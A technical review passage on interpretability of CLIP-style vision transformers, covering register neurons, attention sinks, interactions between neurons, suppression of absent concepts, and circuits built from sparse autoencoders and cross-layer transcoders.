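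Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used the vectors of two patches to tell whether the patches belonged to the same object, with over 90 percent accuracy. They found this signal in CLIP and other ViTs, and report that it guides attention. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) adds that most of the signal fades as the patches get farther apart, so it is weaker on large objects. The signal was about as strong in CLIP as in the other models that had it.

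The most direct test of a product term in a CLIP-style model is in Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa's *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026). They trained small encoders on one-dimensional, ten-pixel images with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for objects. The model they analysed had a single attention layer with four heads and no MLPs or layer normalisation. Each position's vector is therefore the sum of a content vector and a position vector, so the main part of the attention score splits into four products.

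In one head, the part of the attention score that multiplies content in the query by position in the key rose steadily from left to right. That head therefore tended to attend to the object on the right, whatever it was. When Yamamoto and colleagues set this product to zero in all heads, accuracy on new pairs of objects fell to nearly 0.5. The model could still recognise which objects were present but could no longer tell which was on the left. An interaction inside the attention score can therefore carry information that the model needs. But this model had no MLPs, and so no neurons, and Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on photographs work the same way.

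### Patches that draw attention

The best evidence about individual neurons comes from an oddity in attention maps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that many ViTs attend strongly to a few patches of plain background. They studied these patches mainly in DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained on images without captions. In the largest model, 2.37 percent of patches had output vectors with a length (norm) above 150, while most had lengths below 100. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, usually on patches that looked like their neighbours.

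These outlier patches had lost much of their local content. A linear classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8 percent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were far better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft, classification from a single outlier patch was 79.1 percent accurate, compared with 17.1 percent from a single ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

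To fix this, they trained new models with a few extra positions, called registers, that belong to no patch. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and their OpenCLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, from 59.9 to 60.1 percent.

### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed that the outliers come from a small set of neurons and can be moved without retraining the model. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP block of layer 6, and the class token then attends strongly to them. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer had consistently high activations on the outlier patches.

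To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues mark all patches whose vectors are longer than a threshold, 75 in this model. For each neuron in the layers before the outliers form, they average its activation over the marked patches of many images, then keep the ten neurons with the highest averages. For DINOv2's ViT-L/14, they used a threshold of 150 and kept 45 neurons.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether these register neurons cause the outliers. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. Randomly selected neurons did not have this effect, even when given the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the direction in which these neurons write as well as on how active they are.

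The same procedure can move the outliers out of the image. Jiang and colleagues add an extra position, initially all zeros, and copy the register neurons' activations there. The attention maps lose their bright background spots, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stays at 71.3 percent in ViT-B/16 and 76.4 percent in ViT-L/14. Results on other tasks were mixed:

| Test | OpenCLIP | With empty token | DINOv2 | With empty token | With trained registers |
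|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, trained linear classifier | 77.4 | 77.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Segmentation of ADE20k scenes, trained linear classifier (mIoU) | 40.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Segmentation from attention maps (mIoU) | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Finding objects without labels, VOC 2007 (percent correct) | 30.8 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |

The largest gain was in finding objects, and it occurred only in DINOv2. OpenCLIP had less to correct because its heads' values already filter out much of the background noise. Its attention maps did separate objects from background better as measured by mIoU, but their pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent.

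Cleaner attention maps are not always better explanations, either. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that if the class token attends mainly to registers, its attention to the patches may reveal little about what information it uses. The map then looks clean because it leaves out the registers, which receive most of the attention.

Jiang and colleagues also used register neurons against typographic attacks. In about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words written on them, they located the text with text-recognition software and moved the outliers onto the patches containing it. The success rate of the attacks on OpenAI's CLIP fell from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. Painting over the text instead reduced it to 7.6 percent, so moving the outliers worked about as well as removing the text. A plausible explanation is layer normalisation,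 which shrinks everything else at a position when one contribution there is very large. The intervention changed only about 0.02 percent of the model's neurons.

### Why the model needs a sink

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere lowered zero-shot accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. This drop does not necessarily show that the outliers store image information that the classifier needs.

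A further experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that zeroing the register neurons lowered accuracy because it removed a constant that the attention heads relied on, rather than information about the particular image. They kept the neurons at zero and gave each head one extra key and one extra value, both averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, even though the extra key and value were the same for every image.

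Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a sink whose value is zero, and divides the remaining 0.2 among the patches. The sink contributes nothing to the head's output. If the sink disappears, the other weights must sum to 1, so they all grow fivefold, and so does everything other neurons send through the head. A constant key with a value of zero would restore the original output.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found sinks of this kind in pretrained ViTs, mostly in early and middle layers. The values at these sinks were less than a fifth of the usual size. Setting the values to zero made little difference to the final patch vectors, but removing the attention to the sinks was disruptive. In deeper layers, other sinks had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every position, and removing that contribution changed the result.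 Registers do not eliminate either kind of sink, because these extra positions take over both roles.

In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/16, Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main attention sink in early layers and that patches become the main sinks in later layers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a similar order in CLIP's ViT-L/14, where patches with very large values are already visible in layers 9 and 10 and draw attention from all positions in layers 11 to 13.

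### How general the pattern is

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments on more models. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but also found outliers in smaller models. OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many as its much larger ViT-H. Using its outlier patches to classify images gave 69.5 percent accuracy, compared with 59.2 percent for ordinary patches and 75.8 percent for the class token.

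The pattern changes in ViTs that process images at a hierarchy of scales. In one such model, PVT-b2, outliers were worse than ordinary patches for classification but perfect for predicting their own position. In another, Swin-S, they were slightly better for reconstructing their patch's pixels. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the origin of the outliers unresolved. Jiang and colleagues explain how neurons create the outliers in two models, but not why training produces such neurons.

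Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that some patches in DINOv2-L drew a lot of attention without having unusually long output vectors. This may be partly because they measured length at the end of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the outliers in this model shrink in that layer, so they identified them one layer earlier. Similarly, DINOv2-base has no visible outliers at its output, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected patches in it whose vectors were more than ten times the median length, then moved the activity of 2 or 50 neurons to an added register.

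CLIP's ResNets have an attention sink without any unusually long vectors. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman found that the pooling layer's class token attends very strongly to the last position of the feature map, whatever the image shows. The fixed location suggests that the learned position vectors play a part. With no long vectors to start from, Bu and Gandelsman set each neuron to zero in turn, measured how much the attention to the last position changed, and found that fewer than 18 neurons affected it.

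Correcting these neurons with Jiang and colleagues' method raised segmentation mIoU by only 0.36 percent when each class used 100 neuron-head pairs. With more pairs, including the 20,000 that gave the best results, the correction barely changed mIoU or lowered it. Bu and Gandelsman think a better way of choosing the neurons might help.

### What methods with fixed attention leave out

Methods that hold attention fixed measure what a neuron sends through the heads but omit its effect on what other neurons send. The omitted effect is largest for a register neuron that feeds a sink whose value in a head is near zero. The neuron's second-order effect through that head is close to zero, but removing the neuron can change the contributions of every other neuron. Methods for whole patches and heads have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues use the attention weights from the ordinary run without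 explaining them, and Gentile and colleagues analyse only the matrices that determine what a head passes on.

If CLIP classifies a photograph as a dog, such methods can show which neurons supplied the "dog" content, but not which neurons made the heads attend to the dog.

Mean-ablation can also mislead, because a register neuron is very active on only a few patches, and their location varies from image to image. If its activation is 20 on one of 196 patches and zero on the rest, and the location is random, its average at each position is only about 0.1. Replacing its activations with these averages would almost remove the attention sink, even though the neuron's role is nearly the same on every image.

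Researchers can measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on changes in attention by removing the neuron in two separate runs. One run keeps the attention weights of the intact network, and in the other the heads compute new weights. The difference between the two margins is the part of the effect that depends on attention. For two neurons, researchers can measure the interaction as a second difference, which is the effect of removing both neurons minus the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. If this value differs between fixed and recomputed attention, some of the interaction passes through attention.

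## How neurons excite or suppress later neurons

A neuron can also affect the image vector by raising or lowering the inputs to MLP neurons in later layers, which changes how much those neurons write to the residual stream. The second-order formula omits this effect because it includes only a neuron's contributions through attention heads.

A later neuron adds up its inputs, so the earlier neurons' effects are additive until it applies a nonlinear function to the sum. This function makes the earlier neurons interact.

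### Two neurons with a shared target

Suppose that neurons A and B write at a position where a neuron C, in a later layer, computes its activation. Leaving layer normalisation aside, C's input is

$$x_C=\sum_n p_n\,g_n+\text{other terms},\qquad g_n=\langle w_{\text{in}}^{C},\,w^{n}\rangle$$

Here $w_{\text{in}}^{C}$ is C's row in the first matrix of its MLP block, and $w^n$ is the vector that neuron $n$ writes. The link weight $g_n$ depends only on the model's weights. An active neuron excites C if $g_n$ is positive and suppresses it if $g_n$ is negative.

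CLIP's ViTs use GELU as their nonlinearity, or a close approximation to it:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GELU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones, with a bend in between. The table shows C's output in four cases:

| Input without A and B | A adds | B adds | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction |
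|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.159 | 0 | 0 | 0.841 | +0.683 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0 | −0.683 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 2.996 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 5.000 | −0.004 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 2.996 | 4.000 | 1.954 | 2.996 | +0.038 |

When C's input is otherwise −1, A raises C's output by 0.159 if B is absent and by 0.841 if B is present. A and B are synergistic because each brings C closer to the range where it responds strongly. If C adds 0.1 to the margin per unit of activation, their interaction adds 0.068.

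In the reversed case, B cancels A. Without B, A raises C's output by 0.841, but with B, A raises it only from −0.159 to 0. The interaction has the same size as before but the opposite sign.

When C's input is otherwise 3, both pairs are almost additive, so suppression is not always an interaction. If C stays strongly active, B subtracts a fixed amount whether or not A is present.

For small changes, the second derivative of GELU shows where on the curve two neurons interact:

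$$\Delta_{AB}\approx\varphi(x_C)\,(2-x_C^2)\;(p_A g_A)(p_B g_B)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and the baseline for A and B is zero. The first factor is largest at $x_C=0$, changes sign at about ±1.41 and is tiny for inputs beyond about ±4. Everything else written at the position also contributes to $x_C$, so the same two neurons can interact strongly on one patch and hardly at all on another.

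ViT-B/32 has about 9.4 million link weights between two consecutive layers. Researchers can compute them without running the model, but the weights don't show which neurons are active together or how large a later neuron's input is on a given image.

### What is missing for CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues did not analyse how neurons excite or suppress one another, either within a layer or across layers. They note that a "frog" neuron might silence a "dog" neuron, which could weaken their method for generating misleading images. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP classifies as deer, for example, they select the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best match the difference between the two class vectors. They add up these neurons' word weights, give the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model that writes image descriptions, and have an image generator draw the scenes. On average,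 CLIP misclassified 22.7 of 100 dog pictures as deer. In four other tasks, such as making CLIP classify ships as trucks, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. With randomly chosen neurons, it was never above 1.3.

The word scores treat neurons as independent, so a word chosen for one neuron could introduce something that suppresses another. The low success rates are not evidence that this happens because, as Gandelsman and colleagues point out, the language model or the image generator may also leave out important words.

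### Links between single neurons

Most studies of how neurons affect one another measure how much one neuron changes a later one. Single neurons can work as the units in this analysis. In language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of MLP neurons perform as well as equally sparse circuits of learned features.

One way to find links between neurons is to silence one and record which later neurons respond. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) do this for a chosen image, starting from neurons whose activation on that image ranks in the top 1 percent across the dataset. They set one of these neurons to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They accept a link if the fall is exceptionally large and the two neurons share more of their top-activating images than average. They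 then repeat the search from each newly linked neuron until they find no further links.

Each starting neuron gives one circuit. A picture of a scoreboard produced 17, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues worked mainly with supervised ImageNet classifiers but also tested a CLIP ViT. Setting the neurons in its circuits to zero lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 23.8 percent, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 59.8 percent. The circuits clearly contain important neurons, but whether the links between them matter is less clear, because the search starts from the most active neurons, and removing those is likely to do more harm than removing random ones. A better control would remove equally active neurons from outside the circuits.

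The method silences neurons one at a time, so it measures how each neuron affects later neurons but not how several neurons act jointly. Kwon and colleagues describe their score as a first-order approximation, since testing every combination would take far too many runs. They also removed whole circuits at once but did not compare the result with the summed effects of single removals.

### Circuits and generalisation in CLIP

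Integrated gradients are a faster way to estimate links. The method raises an activation from a baseline to its actual value in small steps, averages the gradient of the target over those steps, and multiplies this average by the total change in activation. If A and B rise together in the example with two exciting neurons, each receives a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the correct total, but they don't reflect that either neuron alone raises C's output by only 0.159.

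Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, applied integrated gradients to CLIP models they had trained themselves, mostly with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They wanted to know when CLIP can recognise a class in a visual style it has never seen that class in. To control what the models had seen, they combined photographs with clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple drawings from the Quickdraw dataset.

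More varied training data improved accuracy. Models trained almost only on photographs correctly classified 19.5 percent of sketches of the test classes. Adding all the other styles except sketches raised this to 30.1 percent, and models also trained on sketches of the test classes reached 44.3 percent.

Quickdraw was the exception. One model classified 46.2 percent of the drawings correctly if its training data had included drawings of the same class, but only 0.7 percent if it had not. Yet the model's final image vectors for Quickdraw were fairly well aligned with those for other styles. Kempf and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in the earlier layers.

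The circuit for each class in each style contains the 10 percent of neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the class score, each linked to the three preceding neurons that affected it most. Circuits for the same class in different styles were compared using a similarity score from 0 to 1, which rises when two circuits contain the same neurons with the same neighbours. Quickdraw scored 0.218 on average, while the other styles scored between 0.246 (infographics) and 0.281 (clipart).

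Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared circuitry, and the scores fit this explanation. The model's Quickdraw circuits were about equally separate for classes it had seen in that style (0.218) and classes it had not (0.211). This would be expected if the model had learned a separate way of recognising the drawings that worked only for familiar classes.

But the evidence is a correlation in one model, and the differences in score are small. Quickdraw images also look unlike the others, which could lower both circuit overlap and accuracy. A stronger test would change how much circuitry the styles share and check whether accuracy changes too. The method also measures links between pairs of neurons, as Kwon and colleagues' method does, so it cannot show whether two earlier neurons have a non-additive effect on a third.

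### Groups of neurons

Links between individual neurons can be hard to interpret if the neurons are polysemantic, so *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) links groups of neurons. The paper studies two supervised ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, but not CLIP.

One method describes each neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most. It then looks for up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change this set of patches most. Because trying every combination is impossible, it ranks the previous layer's neurons by integrated gradients, summed over the 50 patches. A clustering step splits each neuron's patches into sets of similar images, and neurons that share a kind of image form a group. A neuron with several meanings can therefore belong to several groups. The link between two groups is the sum of the links between their neurons.

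In ResNet-50, the class "bee" had groups of neurons for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds. Many pictures that the model wrongly classified as bees scored high on petals and green backgrounds. When Cao and colleagues removed those groups, the model no longer predicted "bee", whereas removing random neurons made almost no difference.

They use the word "interaction" for links, but one of their tests comes closer to measuring joint effects. They removed 500 random combinations of neurons from the preceding layer and compared the change in a target neuron's top patches with the sum of the removed neurons' separate scores. The correlation was above 0.6 in every layer for single neurons and weakened as the combinations grew towards 50 neurons.

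Either interactions or the measure itself would produce this pattern. Once most of the 50 original patches have dropped out of the top set, removing more neurons can't change the measure much further. Larger random combinations also have more similar total scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Cao and colleagues did not compute second differences, which would have separated these explanations.

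### Paths with one neuron per layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for a chain of neurons that runs through the whole model. They used three supervised ViTs and a masked autoencoder (a ViT trained first to reconstruct hidden parts of images and then on ImageNet labels), but not CLIP.

Their joint attribution score for $N$ selected neurons can be written as

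$$\mathrm{JAS}=\Big(\sum_{n}\bar a_n\Big)\int_0^1\sum_{l}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar a_1,\dots,\alpha\bar a_N)}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the probability of the correct class, $\bar a_n$ is a neuron's ordinary activation, and $\alpha$ scales all the selected neurons from zero to their ordinary values. The search begins in the first layer and keeps the neuron with the highest score. In each later layer, it adds the neuron that gives the highest joint score with those already selected.

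The score multiplies the sum of all activations by the sum of all gradients, so one neuron's activation also multiplies another neuron's gradient. Despite its name, it therefore does not measure a non-additive joint effect. Suppose $F$ were $3a_1+a_2$, with activations of 1 and 2. The neurons would not interact and their combined effect would be 5, but the score would be 3 × 4 = 12. In the largest ViT, the average score was 1.0086, although removing neurons cannot change a probability by more than 1.

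The score also doesn't measure links between neurons, because computing it involves setting the value of every selected neuron directly. The selected neuron in one layer therefore can't change the one in the next, so a high score doesn't show that information flows along the path.

The method finds important neurons. Setting the path's neurons to zero, one in each layer, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in ViT-B/16, 5.3 points in ViT-L/32 and 26.5 points in the masked autoencoder. Removing the most active neuron in each layer instead barely changed accuracy in the ViTs and lowered it by 2.8 points in the masked autoencoder. Images of the same class often had the same neurons in their paths, and similar classes had similar paths.

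Wang and colleagues also tested how many neurons a model needs. For each class, they used 40 images to find the neurons that appeared most often among the top choices, then tested the pruned model on the other 10. When they kept five neurons per layer and set all the others to zero, accuracy was 54.1 percent with 12 layers. They conclude that most neurons are redundant.

This conclusion goes too far, because they chose which neurons to keep separately for each class. When they tested pictures of sharks, the model had only the neurons they selected for sharks. It might also predict "shark" for many other pictures, and the test would not detect this. Keeping the five most active neurons per layer did almost as well, at 53.2 percent, so the result is little evidence about the paths in particular.

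### How suppression encodes an absent concept

These methods are poorly suited to finding suppression. Kwon and colleagues set negative links to zero. Kempf and colleagues record only the size of the change in the later neuron, so exciting and suppressing neurons look the same. Cao and colleagues keep the sign, but they compute links on the patches that most activate the later neuron. Suppressing neurons are usually barely active on those patches, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline give them almost no weight.

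In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied the consequence of this for supervised image classifiers. They say that a neuron encodes a concept's absence if the concept's presence lowers the neuron's activation. This requires both a negative connection from neurons that detect the concept and a source of positive input, such as another concept or a constant bias. In the reversed case of the GELU example, if A detects a Border Collie's fur and B detects a Leonberger's snout, C responds to the fur only when the snout is missing.

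The images that activate C most would reveal that fur excites it but not that a snout suppresses it, because they contain as little as possible of anything suppressive. Ordinary attribution maps have the same problem. They divide a prediction among the parts of the image, so they can't attribute any of it to the absence of a snout.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to tell whether an image of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. A channel that detected red and blue had a positive connection to the "no green pixel" output, and a channel that detected green had a negative one. On images without green, integrated gradients highlighted only red and blue pixels, although these were equally common in both classes.

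Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the usual methods. One is to look for the images or patches that activate a neuron least, using its value before the nonlinearity. The other is to compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes, so that a Leonberger's snout, for example, can appear as negative evidence for "Border Collie". The same approach could be applied to CLIP by computing neurons' contributions to a margin on images of the rival class.

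### Tests of absent concepts

To test for suppression, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each neuron most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random or one of the eight that activated the neuron least. They averaged the activations over all neurons in the last layer before the classifier:

| Model | Original images | Random patch | Least-activating patch |
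|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The least-activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches for all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the ViT.

These counts probably overstate how much suppression affects the rest of the network. The measurements for the two convolutional networks are averages over the whole image, taken before the final ReLU. A strongly negative value in one corner lowers the average even if the neuron's response to the rest of the image is unchanged. In VGG19, the ReLU would set that negative value to zero.

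The ViT result is an even weaker guide to CLIP. Its 768 "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Hesse and colleagues found that the class token hardly reacted to the patches, so they measured the lowest value over all positions instead. But in CLIP's ViTs, the image vector comes from the class token.

Measuring changes in predictions avoids the problem with averages. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important neuron in the second-to-last layer and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the image's border. The prediction changed for 84 percent of images, compared with 8 percent for random patches. Most of these changes could have happened because the patches showed parts of other objects. When Hesse and colleagues prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress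 neurons, predictions changed for 8.2 percent of images, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches. Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, but far fewer than the 84 percent figure suggests.

The same study shows why ignoring absent concepts can be risky. Hesse and colleagues trained a model to classify skin lesions on images where every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A common remedy penalises the model during training if the coloured patch contributes to the correct answer, "benign". With this penalty, the model still recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions when they had a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output as well raised this to 43 percent. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 percent, matching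 a model trained without them.

These tests show that something in the image suppresses a neuron or an output, but they don't identify which earlier neurons are responsible or whether their effects are additive. To test this in CLIP, researchers could silence two earlier neurons, one suspected of suppressing a later neuron and one that excites that same neuron, separately and together, and record the later neuron's activation and the margin.

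## Circuits behind a single class

A link between two neurons mixes several functions when either neuron is polysemantic. Neuron 2914 in ViT-B/32, for example, pushes the output towards both yachts and cars. If an earlier neuron that responds to wheels excites it, the link strengthens the push towards yachts as well as cars. Removing neuron 2914 to test its role in recognising cars also removes whatever it does for boats. Circuits built from single neurons, like those of Kwon and colleagues, have the same problem, so a circuit for "sports car" could include connections that the model uses only for boats.

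Some researchers therefore replace neurons with learned features that respond to fewer things. Others work with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and look for the connections between them that a class depends on.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector from inside a model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list of thousands. One common version computes

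$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position and $z$ has one entry per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise.

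A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. An SAE thus describes what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) traces to Anthropic, the features of one layer also contribute to the predicted outputs of later MLP blocks:

$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l'\to l}\,z^{\,l'}$$

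Learned features can still be polysemantic. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) provides SAEs for CLIP's base models that replace 768 coordinates with 49,152 features. In ViT-B/32, about 500 features were active on each patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in SAEs for the small language model GPT-2. Some features still had several meanings in versions limited to 64 or 128 active features.

### The tennis ball, layer by layer

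*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) presents circuits of SAE features for three ViTs, including CLIP's ViT-B/16. The researchers trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer, so the features reflect the outputs of both attention heads and MLP blocks. In a blind test, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated the features easier to interpret than neurons.

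The method averages each feature's activation over all positions in the image. It then estimates the importance of a link from a feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose $u$ is 3 and $u'$ is 1. If each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.2 to the score, the link's importance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2.

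To build a circuit, the method selects the $k$ most important features in the last layer. It then selects the $k$ features in the previous layer with the strongest links to those, and repeats this step back to the first layer. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the method also removes or rescales some of the paths they pass through. The whole calculation takes a few seconds per image.

For a picture of a tennis ball, CLIP's circuit contained these features:

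| Layer | What the features respond to |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The background of the ball |
| 2 and 3 | The ball's texture |
| 4 | Edges on both sides of the ball, and its lower edge |
| 5 | A round object |
| 6 | Several round objects |
| 7 and 8 | Balls |
| 9 | The characteristic stripes of a tennis ball |

The sequence is plausible, but people wrote the descriptions after looking at the images and patches that activated each feature most. Such images rarely show what suppresses a feature, as Hesse and colleagues found for neurons. The circuit could therefore include features whose role depends partly on something being absent.

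An intervention on a supervised ViT provides stronger evidence that these circuits can identify what a model relies on. Many freight cars in ImageNet are covered in graffiti, and the circuit for one freight car picture included a graffiti feature. The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes and tested how well the model could then tell pictures of the class from pictures that showed only the misleading object. The score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9 and 84.8 percent). A method that analysed the whole training set for each class reached 0.917.

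### Tests of faithfulness

To test whether a circuit is enough to reproduce a prediction, the researchers replaced all features outside it with their median activations and measured

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full set of features, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every feature at its median. A value of 100 percent means that the circuit fully restores the class score. On 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the results were:

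| Circuit made of | CLIP | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Selected neurons | 32.4 | 61.4 |
| Random features | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Selected features | 82.3 | 94.1 |

These percentages summarise circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so they do not show how faithful a circuit small enough to draw is, such as the one for the tennis ball.

Since the features replace the residual stream, the "neurons" in this comparison appear to be the stream's coordinates, not the MLP neurons that earlier sections describe. The low score for CLIP is therefore weak evidence against circuits of MLP neurons.

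Faithfulness concerns the final score, not the links inside the circuit. To test those links, the researchers removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. In CLIP, the average reduction was 53.8 percent, compared with 31.1 percent in random circuits. The links are stronger than chance, but much of the reduction also occurs when the features are chosen at random.

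The circuits also leave out much of the mechanism. The gradient from one layer to the next passes through both attention and an MLP block, and the circuit shows only their combined effect. Averaging over positions hides whether a feature on one patch affected the same patch, another patch or the class token. SAEs also don't reproduce the residual stream exactly, so some links start from an error term with no description.

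### Circuits from cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders come closer to the MLP neurons, because they replace the blocks that contain them. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, put the predicted outputs into CLIP and measured its zero-shot accuracy. For ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, they obtained these results with 128 active features per position:

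| MLP outputs replaced | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Class token, all layers | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Patches, all layers | 68.7 | 81.4 |
| All positions, layers 7 to 11 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| All positions, all layers | 68.9 | 80.9 |

The replacement does well on the class token, but this is a fairly easy test. Gandelsman and colleagues had already shown, in other CLIP models, that averages can replace the MLP blocks' direct contributions there with little loss. Almost all of the loss in ViT-B/32 comes from the patches, where errors in early layers accumulate. Ordinary transcoders, which predict each layer only from its own input, did slightly better in the hardest case, at 70.1 percent. The connections across layers make the model easier to analyse but don't make the replacement more accurate.

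Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders to build two kinds of circuit, one for the model in general and one for a single image. The global circuit starts from a weight between two features, $s$ and $t$:

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle\sum_{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{\,s,l},\;W_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\Big\rangle$$

The sum is what $s$ writes to the layers between the two features, and the inner product measures how strongly this excites $t$. Like the link weight between two neurons, the inner product doesn't measure whether the two features are ever active together, so Chen, Li and Peng multiply it by how often both are active. The global circuit therefore depends on a dataset as well as the trained weights.

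In a test of the global circuits on 50 ImageNet classes, mean-ablating the ten earlier features with the largest weights for each class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60 to 22 percent. Accuracy was 66 percent when random features were ablated, but these may hardly have been active on the images. A better comparison is with the features that were most often active together with those of the class. Ablating ten of these lowered accuracy only to 50 percent, so the weights add information beyond co-activation. Ablating the features with the largest weights had a smaller effect in DINO, a ViT trained without labels or captions, where accuracy fell from 76 to 62 percent.

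To find the circuit for a single image, Chen, Li and Peng multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of a later feature with respect to it. They sum the products over all positions and keep the strongest links between features. In CLIP's circuit for a picture of a school bus, early features responded to colours and textures, such as blue or a grid. Later ones responded to wheels and windows, and the last ones to working vehicles and school buses.

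On CLIP, these circuits were on average 24.4 percent more faithful than SAE circuits with the same number of features and the same sparsity. But Chen, Li and Peng chose those settings (6,144 features, with about 35 active at a time) by testing transcoders. They may suit SAEs less well, since the CLIP SAEs of Joseph and colleagues had about 500 active features per patch.

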